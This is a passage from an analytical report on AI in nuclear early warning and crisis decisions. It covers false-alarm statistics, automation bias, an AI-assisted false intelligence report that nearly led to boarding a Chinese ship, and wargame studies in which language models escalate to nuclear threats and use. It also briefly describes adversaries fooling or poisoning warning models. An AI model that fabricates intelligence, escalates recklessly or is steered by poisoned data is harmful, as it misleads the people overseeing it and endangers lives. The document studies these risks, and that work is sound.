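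Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, since people had judged the data correctly and nobody had taken an irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same errors could have had worse results during a period of high tension or a Soviet missile test. The arithmetic supports his argument, because an alarm is more believable when an attack is already more likely. The two senators worried instead about whether officers busy tracing false data would recognise a real attack that followed it.

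Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would "almost certainly" have taken the November 1979 simulation for a real attack. This is plausible if the simulation had replaced everything the AI received, because engineers would probably train such a system on simulated attacks, and it would then classify this one as an attack with high confidence. But the false data did not replace the direct sensor feeds. A program without AI could have flagged the mismatch in seconds by comparing those feeds with NORAD's display.

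### Errors the rulebook expects

According to Hayes, STRATCOM's 2011 rulebook for missile warning says that the potential for anomalous reports is adjustable but "can never be eliminated". A classifier works in much the same way, because engineers choose the score at which it reports a missile. Lowering that score catches more real launches but also produces more false alarms.

The right setting depends on who receives the warning. For troops near a battlefield, the rulebook prioritizes speed and accepts more false reports, because a short-range missile arrives within minutes and taking cover unnecessarily does little harm. For warnings that go to the president, it says there is "little room for error". Both kinds of warning rely on the same satellites and some of the same ground equipment. A model tuned to protect troops could therefore be dangerous if engineers reused it for the president's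 warnings without changing the setting.

The rulebook also has precautions against careless reports. In peacetime, an operator in the battlefield warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing a button twice. In a crisis or war, the site's commander can reduce this to one action. That saves time but removes a check when operators are under the most pressure. An operator who sends a false report must cancel it immediately and tell the users on a conference call. If faulty equipment keeps producing errors, the unit can disconnect it from the network.

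STRATCOM measures the performance of battlefield warnings in ten ways, but these are blacked out in the public version of the rulebook. Outsiders therefore have no official error rate to compare with an AI system's. Hayes also criticises the rulebook's repeated requirement for "unambiguous" information, since real events are often ambiguous. A classifier that always output "attack" or "no attack" would appear to meet this requirement while hiding the uncertainty.

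### No nuclear wars to learn from

Paul Scharre, who once led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons, raised a more basic objection at a January 2025 debate covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*: "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" Self-driving cars have abundant data from real roads, and they still sometimes hit parked vehicles. Scharre expected AI to fail in a nuclear crisis because it would differ from anything in the AI's training. Worse, people might come to trust the AI after years of good performance in peacetime.

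This objection is weaker for detecting a single missile, which doesn't require data from a nuclear war because countries launch missiles and space rockets all the time. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that data on ballistic missile launches already exist. For new or rarely tested missiles, engineers can add simulations based on the physics of rocket engines. Recordings of sunlight, aircraft and harmless launches can teach a classifier what to ignore.

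There are no real examples of a large nuclear attack, in which hundreds of missiles might rise together while explosions or cyberattacks disable some of the sensors. There are few examples of a warning system failing during a crisis. Engineers can simulate these events, but the simulations depend on assumptions about what an enemy would do. If every simulated attack begins with a large salvo, a model may learn to dismiss a small one.

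General-purpose AI models have become much better at unfamiliar problems since Scharre spoke, so his claim that AI cannot adapt to novelty is now too strong. Such a model might help officers think of explanations that a narrow classifier would miss. But it would have no record of a real nuclear attack either, and nobody could check its judgement against one.

### Three million clean days

Testing can put a limit on how often a system fails, but very low failure rates take an enormous number of tests to establish. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians often set this chance at 5%:

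(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

This is called the rule of three. A system that passes 1,000 trials without a failure probably fails less than three times in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If a trial is one day of operation, the rule gives these requirements:

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean days needed | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months |
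| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8,200 years |

A single failure raises the last requirement to about 4.7 million days.

A single combined model would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million to match the two independent sensors in the earlier example, and confirming that rate would take 8,200 years. Each independent sensor needs a rate of only one in 1,000, which eight years without a false alarm could establish. Evidence that the sensors fail independently would still come mainly from physics and careful design, because simultaneous false alarms should be too rare to count.

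Treating each missile launch as a trial would be quicker, but at 20 launches a shift and three shifts a day, three million launches would still take about 140 years. Computers can run three million simulated trials much faster, but a perfect score would show only that the system works in the simulator. Replaying one recording three million times would provide even less evidence, because the trials would not be independent. The rule also assumes that future conditions will resemble the tests, so a clean peacetime record is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a war.

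### Deliberate deception

The rule of three also assumes that nobody is trying to cause a failure. A weakness that affects one input in a million would hardly matter if those inputs occurred at random, but an enemy who found it could use it every time. Attackers could fool a warning model or tamper with its training data, as they could with network-defence software. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) adds that a fooled deep-learning system may give its wrong answer with high confidence. Training the system on examples of such attacks made it more resistant, but no known method removed the weakness completely. Hruby and Miller note that tampering with training data is often hard to detect before the system makes a mistake.

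A country would rarely want to convince a nuclear-armed opponent that an attack was under way, since it might become the target of retaliation. It would have more reason to hide a real attack, or to cause so many false alarms that officers stopped trusting the system. A third country or a terrorist group might have fewer reasons to avoid provoking a war. Separate sensors with separate models also offer some protection here, because an attacker would have to fake matching evidence in both.

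### How AI could reduce false alarms

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who has also worked for the defence company Anduril, opposed Scharre in the 2025 debate. She argued that if AI can recognise a pattern or predict a flight path faster, the military should use it to give the president more time. Scharre had accepted part of this case in the 2019 paper with Horowitz and colleagues, which says that well-designed automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time. It cites the safety benefits of automation in airliners and nuclear power plants.

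Better software might have prevented some past false alarms. In October 1979, it might have recognised the falling rocket body. GAO found that NORAD's computers were too limited to use the most accurate method for most of the more than 4,000 objects it was tracking in space. Faster predictions might have ruled out Oregon as a target sooner during the Soviet exercise in March 1980. Software that compared messages with sensor data could have caught the faulty chip's errors, though a better missile classifier would not have fixed the problem.

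AI could make a warning system much more reliable if it kept the sensors independent. In the invented example, if AI cuts one sensor's false alarms by a factor of ten without missing more attacks, the chance that a double alarm is right rises from 91% to 99%. Now suppose engineers instead use one model for both sensors. It cuts each sensor's false alarms by a factor of ten, but a tenth of those that remain appear on both. A double alarm is then right only about half the time, so the system is less reliable than before even though each sensor is more accurate.

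Engineers could test Mineiro's claim by running AI alongside the existing system for several years, without letting it affect any alert. They would compare how many false alarms each produced and how quickly each dismissed them. The comparison would be fair only if both detected the same share of real launches and simulated attacks, since a system can avoid false alarms by reporting almost nothing. Engineers should also count how often the same false alarm appeared on both sensors.

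Harder tests would use events missing from the model's training data. Engineers could leave every example of one missile type, or all the data from one war, out of training and then test the model on what they left out. They could also recreate the faults of 1979 and 1980 and ask independent specialists to try to cause errors with deceptive inputs. Hruby and Miller want rigorous tests of this kind before any deployment and continuous checks afterwards, though in 2021 they judged methods for testing AI to be at a very early stage. These tests would have to run on a separate copy of the system so that a simulated attack could not reach the live displays again.

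## Does a human in the loop keep the decision human?

Testing can't catch every error in a warning system, so governments rely on a person to catch the rest. This works if the person has evidence that didn't come from the AI and enough time to look at it. Otherwise, a president or officer may formally approve a decision that the AI's output has already settled.

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people who imagine a human in the loop are presumably thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rejected a false warning of an American attack in 1983. Officers working with better systems may not have the same reasons to doubt a warning.

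### What Petrov knew

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren went off, and a screen displayed a warning that the United States had launched a missile. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Over the next few minutes it reported four more missiles.

An attack was easier to believe because relations with Washington were terrible and, three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Petrov's instructions were to base his report on the computer's output, but he telephoned his superiors and reported a malfunction. No missiles arrived. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

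Accounts of Petrov's reasoning rely mostly on interviews he gave years later. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because an attack with only five would leave the United States open to massive retaliation. He was an engineer who knew the satellite system well, and he thought the Soviet Union had put it into service too early. Colleagues checking the satellite pictures could see no missile, and the ground radars had reported nothing. Still, he put the odds of a real attack at about 50-50.

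Some of these reasons were better than others. Radars can't detect missiles that are still below the horizon, so the lack of radar confirmation meant little in the first few minutes. The small number of missiles was evidence of a false alarm, but an attack meant to kill the Soviet leadership might also have started with a handful. His distrust of the new system was well founded, but it is the one reason that better engineering would remove.

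There were also safeguards after Petrov. If he had confirmed the attack, more senior officers would still have had to act on his report, and the radars would soon have contradicted it. Nobody knows what those officers would have done. Petrov thought a career soldier on the same shift might well have followed the instructions.

### A system with a better record

Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, imagine an American counterpart to Petrov in 2028. The sergeant works at the Buckley base in Colorado and has always checked alarms against the raw sensor data, but new machine-learning software has made that data inaccessible. When the software reports a missile, he has less than two minutes to evaluate the warning and nothing to compare it with, and he wonders who he is to question the machine.

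The story is invented, but the reason for his trust is realistic. Attacks are so rare that a system which reports "no attack" every day will be right every day. After ten years, officers will have seen about 3,650 correct reports. A program that could never report anything else would have the same record, so the record provides almost no evidence about whether to believe the system's first warning. Falcone and colleagues expect people to draw the wrong conclusion from such a record, especially people far removed from the original data.

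Something similar happened with a simpler system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as a missile diving towards the battery. A human had to approve the shot, and did. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognising threats and included little on identifying false alarms. They also had poor communications with other units, which might have told them the plane was friendly.

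The Patriot crew thought they were about to die, and officers in a nuclear warning centre might think the same. But the Patriot crew could fire on their own, whereas American warning officers can only report.

### What the experiments found

Much of the evidence for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, comes from aviation. Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some students had only the instrument gauges, while others also had a computer aid that announced events requiring a response. The researchers warned the second group that the aid could fail but the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time because they had stopped checking the gauges, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges.

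Professionals make the same kind of mistake. In *Automation Bias*, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998) put 25 airline pilots in a simulator, where a computer message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who saw the message eventually shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. With a similar false memory, an officer in a warning conference might sincerely give the wrong answer when asked whether anything else supports the warning.

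These studies are small and predate modern AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger one, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could then receive advice from an AI system or a human analyst and change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either highly competent or less so.

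The results depended on how much people knew about AI, how difficult the task was, and how competent the adviser was said to be. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Senior officials who have used a chatbot for a year but have never studied how it fails may therefore be a particular concern.

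Participants in that survey were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Missile-warning crews train for years, which could make them more sceptical or more obedient. The aversion result also matters because a president who distrusts AI might dismiss a correct warning. The experiments show that human review can fail badly under realistic conditions, but they don't establish how often it would fail in a nuclear warning centre.

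### The Chinese ship

A case from spring 2026 shows how AI can mislead people long before anyone is asked to approve an attack. During the war with Iran, a false intelligence report prepared with the help of AI nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. The report claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which CNN published on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

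*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also used AI to write this up as a standard intelligence report, which then circulated in the military. The familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary, checked work.

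The military prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air. According to the CNN text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials checked the underlying intelligence only just before the planned operation. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot was wrong, and the operation stopped. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

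CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations headquarters for the Pacific responded to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It did not name the officials who caught the mistake or explain what made them look again, so it is hard to know whether a required check worked or somebody happened to be curious.

People did stop the operation, which is a point in favour of human control. But several people had apparently accepted the report by then, and they avoided the mistake because someone checked the original evidence. Another signature on the boarding order would not have helped. They also had time to check, since a ship takes days to cross an ocean, while an officer at NORAD or STRATCOM has a few minutes to assess a missile warning.

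Keating quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, as saying, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." These officers didn't ask where their information came from or tell colleagues how uncertain it was. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

### How AI could reach the president unnoticed

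The ship report came from outside the nuclear command system, which is the route that worries Shanahan most. Even if a government banned AI from every warning centre, the president's information about the enemy could still come partly from AI.

Suppose an analyst's AI tool reports that China is moving nuclear missiles out of their bases, and the analyst adds a note that the identification is uncertain. A regional headquarters summarises the report, an intelligence agency includes the summary in a daily assessment, and an adviser condenses that into one sentence for the president. If each step has an 80% chance of keeping the note, the president has only about a 51% chance of hearing it. If the note is lost, the people at the end of the chain can't take the AI's uncertainty into account, because nobody has told them about it.

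Summaries lost caveats before AI, but Shanahan argues that AI adds the risk of errors spreading between connected systems, as one model's output becomes another's input. An enemy could also feed these systems fake audio or video of a leader, or false reports aimed at particular warning indicators. He wants governments to map these indirect influences before a crisis, since nobody may have time to trace them during one.

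AI could also affect the opponent's decision. Lin imagines a government that lets AI launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites in a conventional war. If those satellites also support nuclear forces, the other side may think a nuclear attack is coming. The AI would have no connection to nuclear command, and both presidents would still make their own decisions.

Human approval of conventional strikes has already failed to catch bad intelligence. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including, according to Agahi, at least 123 children. Keating attributes the strike to data, probably outdated, in Maven, a targeting system that uses AI. How much the AI contributed remains in dispute, and old data can mislead people even without AI. But the school was one of 1,000 targets that American forces struck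 that day, and checking every entry is much harder at that pace.

### Accurate facts and bad judgement

Better information doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI could help cause a nuclear war even if it never recommended a strike, because its outputs would reach leaders who already have trouble grasping what nuclear weapons do. One reason they have trouble is "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims.

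The essay describes a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end it sooner with no more American troop deaths. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6% of them supported it. Among those who read that it would kill 2 million, support was still 27.6%.

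When participants then saw both strikes side by side, support for the one that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40%. Most of that support was for the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 and looked moderate by comparison. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the paper on these experiments, adds that people opposed to nuclear weapons become more accepting of their use as expected American troop deaths rise.

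Software that prepares options could list a small, a medium and a large nuclear strike on one page. The president would then be likely to compare them with one another, and the small one may look restrained even if every casualty estimate is correct. The black book can have the same effect, but software could produce new comparisons each time the crisis changed.

Slovic and Lin also worry that AI can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can absorb them. In their hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official interprets this as possible preparation by the other side. The danger comes from that interpretation and the lack of time to question it.

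The survey questioned members of the public and didn't involve AI, so it can't show how much worse AI would make a president's judgement. It does show that accuracy alone is not enough. The overload argument is plausible too, though software could also reduce the number of reports by discarding duplicates and irrelevant ones, if its buyers ask for that.

### People also fail without AI

The survey also weakens the case for leaving people unaided, because the participants made these choices without any machine to mislead them. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) names four biases that can affect nuclear decisions: overconfidence, underestimating how long plans will take, trusting one's own judgements more than the evidence justifies, and giving too much weight to whichever goal stands out most. McDermott is especially concerned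 about authoritarian leaders, because institutions and public opinion constrain them less.

AI might correct some human mistakes. Petrov had to guess that his satellites were faulty, but modern software could compare the sun's position with the sensor's angle and flag a likely reflection within seconds. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to eliminate false missile tracks. AI could also look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor.

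Agahi warns that AI may lack the political context needed to tell whether a launch is a real threat. The concern is fair, but political context can also make a false alarm more believable. In September 1983 it made an American attack seem more likely, and Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false partly because he gave more weight to technical facts.

The useful comparison is between an officer alone and an officer with a particular tool. The officer with the tool will do better if it points to evidence that the officer then checks, but may do worse if the officer stops checking because the tool is there, as the students in the flying experiment did. One cautious design would let AI flag reasons to doubt a warning but never increase the official confidence in it. This could cause officers to dismiss a real attack, but for a country with submarines that can retaliate later, that mistake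 is usually less dangerous than launching because of a false alarm.

### What would change in the warning conference

Suppose that five minutes into a warning conference, an AI display shows 12 missiles heading for the United States, with 96% confidence that they are real. Officers at NORAD and STRATCOM have to decide whether to grade the threat as medium or high, which would bring in the president. The main proposals for keeping human judgement meaningful would affect this decision in very different ways.

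In the half-hour case, Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule might put an "AI-generated" label on the display, which would give the officers a reason for doubt but nothing specific to check. Over several days, the label could be quite valuable. A reader of the ship report who knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have asked for the cargo list on the first day. But the rule would have to cover analysts far outside nuclear command. The label should also name the specific claim that came from AI and say whether anyone had compared it with the source, because a general label will be easy to ignore once most reports involve some AI.

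**Independent evidence** would change the conference most. An officer with access to the raw satellite data, and to the radar data when it arrived, would give a grade before seeing the AI's result, so everyone on the call would see any disagreement. Direct sensor feeds showed in this way that the apparent attack of November 1979 was false. But the military would have to keep training people to read raw data after software had made that work seem unnecessary. Independent evidence also can't always arrive early enough, because the radars need ten minutes or more.

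Lin begins the five principles by arguing that "human in the loop" is too weak a standard. An AI system could process all the sensor data and give the president one confident recommendation. The president would technically be in the loop but would have no other information to use. Lin prefers "meaningful human control", which, applied to this call, would require the officers to have some basis for rejecting the 96% figure.

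The second principle is to judge AI together with a country's forces and plans. If the United States had no silo missiles, it would have much less reason to launch on warning, so the officers' grade would no longer start a seven-minute countdown. The third principle, which would change nothing on the call, is that countries shouldn't depend on agreements between governments to limit AI, because these would be almost impossible to verify.

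Lin's fourth principle is that governments can limit their own use of AI by applying the tests that favour using it for force scheduling over crisis advice. Applying them would probably keep the 96% score off the display, since the officers have little time to review it and a mistake could be catastrophic. The fifth is that AI can strengthen human control, for example by recognising authorised people from the way they walk or flagging signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable. This could make it more likely that the right people are on the call, but it wouldn't help them judge the missiles.

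The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes testing AI and its operators together before deployment. Testers would measure how often a model invents information, using realistic and, if necessary, classified data. They would also attack the system and observe how operators behave when tired, distracted or under pressure. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply the framework.

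This would measure how often trained crews reject a false AI warning, which the automation-bias experiments can't do. The measurement would take many trials. If 60 crews each faced one planted false warning and all rejected it, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. The officers at minute five would not notice the framework, but if crews had done badly in the tests, those officers might not have the display.

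The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how accidents, misunderstandings or unauthorised people could cause nuclear use. AI undermines two assumptions that older reviews could rely on, that equipment behaves roughly as designed and that engineers can test it properly. The people who build advanced models and those who run nuclear operations also seldom understand each other's work.

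A framework might approve each tool separately, while a review could trace information through the whole system. It might find, for example, that the AI display and a supposedly separate intelligence report both depend on the same model. Fixing that before a crisis would give the officers two independent sources. However, suppliers can update AI software every few weeks, so a review held every few years would soon be out of date unless major updates triggered a new one.

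Falcone and colleagues would change the deadline to allow more time for checking a warning. They support "decide-under-attack", an idea from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning turned out to be false. Officers could then keep checking the warning after minute five, perhaps until sensors had confirmed a nuclear explosion.

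Under the plan, the strike would go ahead if the president died or lost contact with the forces, so a false warning combined with a communications failure could start a war. Falcone and colleagues reply that if no attack had taken place, other ways of reaching the forces would still work. That is probably true of an accident, but less certain if an enemy had faked the warning and cut the communications on purpose. A president could avoid this risk by giving no order until it was clear whether the attack was real, and relying on the submarines to retaliate if it was.

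## What do language models do when they play the leader in a nuclear crisis?

Language models that play national leaders in simulated crises readily make nuclear threats, and in some games they use nuclear weapons in almost every match. How far they escalate depends heavily on the rules, the goal and the wording of the prompt. The same model has looked reckless in one study and restrained in another, which is a good reason not to rely on its advice in a real crisis.

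### The games of 2024

Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early games, with models in charge of invented countries. The five models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. Most of them escalated, some started arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear attacks. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the study, said the AI was "always playing Curtis LeMay", a Cold War American general known for his enthusiasm for nuclear weapons.

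In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the experts would have been slower than the models to use nuclear weapons. The models in both studies are long out of date, but most later studies lack a human comparison group.

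### Twenty-one games at King's College London

Most of the recent headlines come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

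On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only a description of each option, not the number assigned to it, which was 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack.

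Payne counted how often the games reached four levels. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played itself:

| Level reached | Share of games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or above) | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities (850 or above) | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
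| All-out nuclear attack (1,000) | Three attacks in total | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Of the three all-out attacks, only Gemini's was deliberate. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a campaign of several smaller strikes in another, but simulated accidents turned both into all-out attacks.

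GPT-5.2 also behaved differently when a game had a deadline. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, while the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the "tactical use" level 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its games. In one game, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

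The models never made a concession in roughly 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 options gave something up, if only as a gesture. When they backed down, they just used less force. Nuclear threats usually failed, since opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

### Where the 95% comes from

The widely quoted 95% could refer to either of two results in Payne's paper. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games (20 of 21), and the paper also reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95% of games. The university's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to signalling. Later accounts often refer to tactical use or don't distinguish between the two. For example, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes models that "reached for the nuclear trigger 95%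 of the time".

Even the second figure may overstate nuclear use. It seems to count every choice numbered 450 or above, which includes two options that are only threats: targeting major cities while demanding surrender (850), and a final warning (950). A model that jumped straight to one of these would be counted as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne writes that models made such threats three times before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold. If those were three separate games in which nobody used a weapon later, the correct figure would still be 17 games out of 21, or 81%.

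Nuclear use occurred in many games but made up a small share of decisions. In one of the paper's counts, which excludes final turns, only 28 choices were at 450 or above, about 4% of all decisions. A typical game contained many turns of diplomacy, conventional fighting and threats, with a few nuclear strikes at most.

### What the rules rewarded

The scoring encouraged escalation. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the higher-numbered action, and the bigger the gap, the more territory moved. The models couldn't see the numbers, but they could learn from what had happened on earlier turns. Threatening to destroy cities also gained much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the models had an incentive to use one.

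A side that gained enough territory won immediately, before its opponent could retaliate. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 when GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright. Real leaders would have to consider the other side's submarines, which could still retaliate. The game scored territory and military losses but not civilian deaths.

Some of the prompts also pushed the models toward escalation. All three all-out attacks happened in two scenarios. In one, the models were told that the side striking first "will likely survive and dominate" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In the other, they were reminded of the taboo against nuclear weapons but told that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Both scenarios also had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that the games can't separate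 the effect of a deadline from that of the story that came with it.

The models also seem to differ from each other in ways the rules don't explain, but 21 games are too few to measure those differences precisely. When each model played itself in a dispute without a deadline, GPT-5.2's game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude's game reached nuclear use on turn 4. Claude also began one of the "strike first" games by returning its forces to their original positions, reasoning that the intelligence might be wrong.

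### One model, very different results

Later tests used different game designs and got different results. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a few runs by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. Two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war, even after the analysts gave one of them extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts instead told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

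League and Dawson suspect that the escalation in earlier studies came from the goals the games set. They ran too few games to establish this, and their setup differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since it let models choose both their goals and their moves freely. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing each feature separately. This would be cheap and address the most important open question about these games.

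Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger test that wasn't a game. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models which of five actions, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use, a real country should take. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) is at the other extreme. It tests nine models on a single move in what the prompt presents as an academic game. The model advises a nuclear-armed country whose leaders expect to beat an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching guarantees victory with no possible retaliation. Five of the nine models launched in most runs of every version of the scenario, even when their side was already winning.

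GPT-5.2 took part in Payne's games and both of these tests:

| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions to a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a fictional country | 17% of the time, possibly including threats |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a fictional country | 100% of the time, possibly including threats |
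| Touchent | Advise a country that faces no retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

Some of this gap comes from counting whole games in one study and single answers in another. One of Payne's games contained about 31 decisions on average, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 0.47

A rate that looks reassuring for one answer may be alarming over a long crisis, although decisions in a crisis aren't independent. The rest of the gap must come mainly from the instructions in the prompts and rules.

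Small changes to a prompt can also affect how often a model launches. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write out all of its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93%, although the instruction was not about strategy.

Repeating a question can also change the answer. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the crisis prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. Answers also varied by country, with nuclear options making up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

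### Do the games tell us anything about people?

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that these games provide data about language models, not about the people who would fight a nuclear war. Human players bring professional experience and habits to a wargame, and researchers can ask them afterwards why they acted as they did. A model also writes out its reasons, but nobody can be sure that those reasons produced its choice.

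They suspect that the models learned to escalate from what strategists have written. The classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but say much less about accepting defeat or ending a war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a threat has to be believable to deter anyone, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but seems incomplete, because training data alone can't explain why the models in League and Dawson's first games escalated only when the goal changed.

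League and Dawson agree that the games study models, but consider that worthwhile because people and AI may increasingly make decisions together. They also argue that running one model thousands of times would not reveal its bias, just as repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale gives a precise but wrong answer. Finding the bias requires comparing the model with something else, such as human players.

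Human players might also use nuclear weapons often under Payne's rules. *Play to prevent* (European Leadership Network, 2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame with human players that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Players know that nobody will die, and a game gives them reasons to act when a real leader might wait. Nobody has published a comparison with human experts playing Payne's games. If the experts also used nuclear weapons in 95% of games, the models' rate would mostly be a result of the game's design, but a human rate of 20% would be strong evidence that these models are more dangerous than people.

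A model that plays a leader also differs from a tool that advises one. AI Frontiers objects that the studies assume more trust in AI than any leader would show. But an adviser can still influence a decision, especially where automation bias is strong. Calling the model an adviser doesn't reliably make it cautious either. Touchent's models and those in the benchmark both gave advice, and their answers were at opposite extremes. None of these tests included a person who could question the advice, reject it or ask for another option.

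### A warning, or a tool for analysts?

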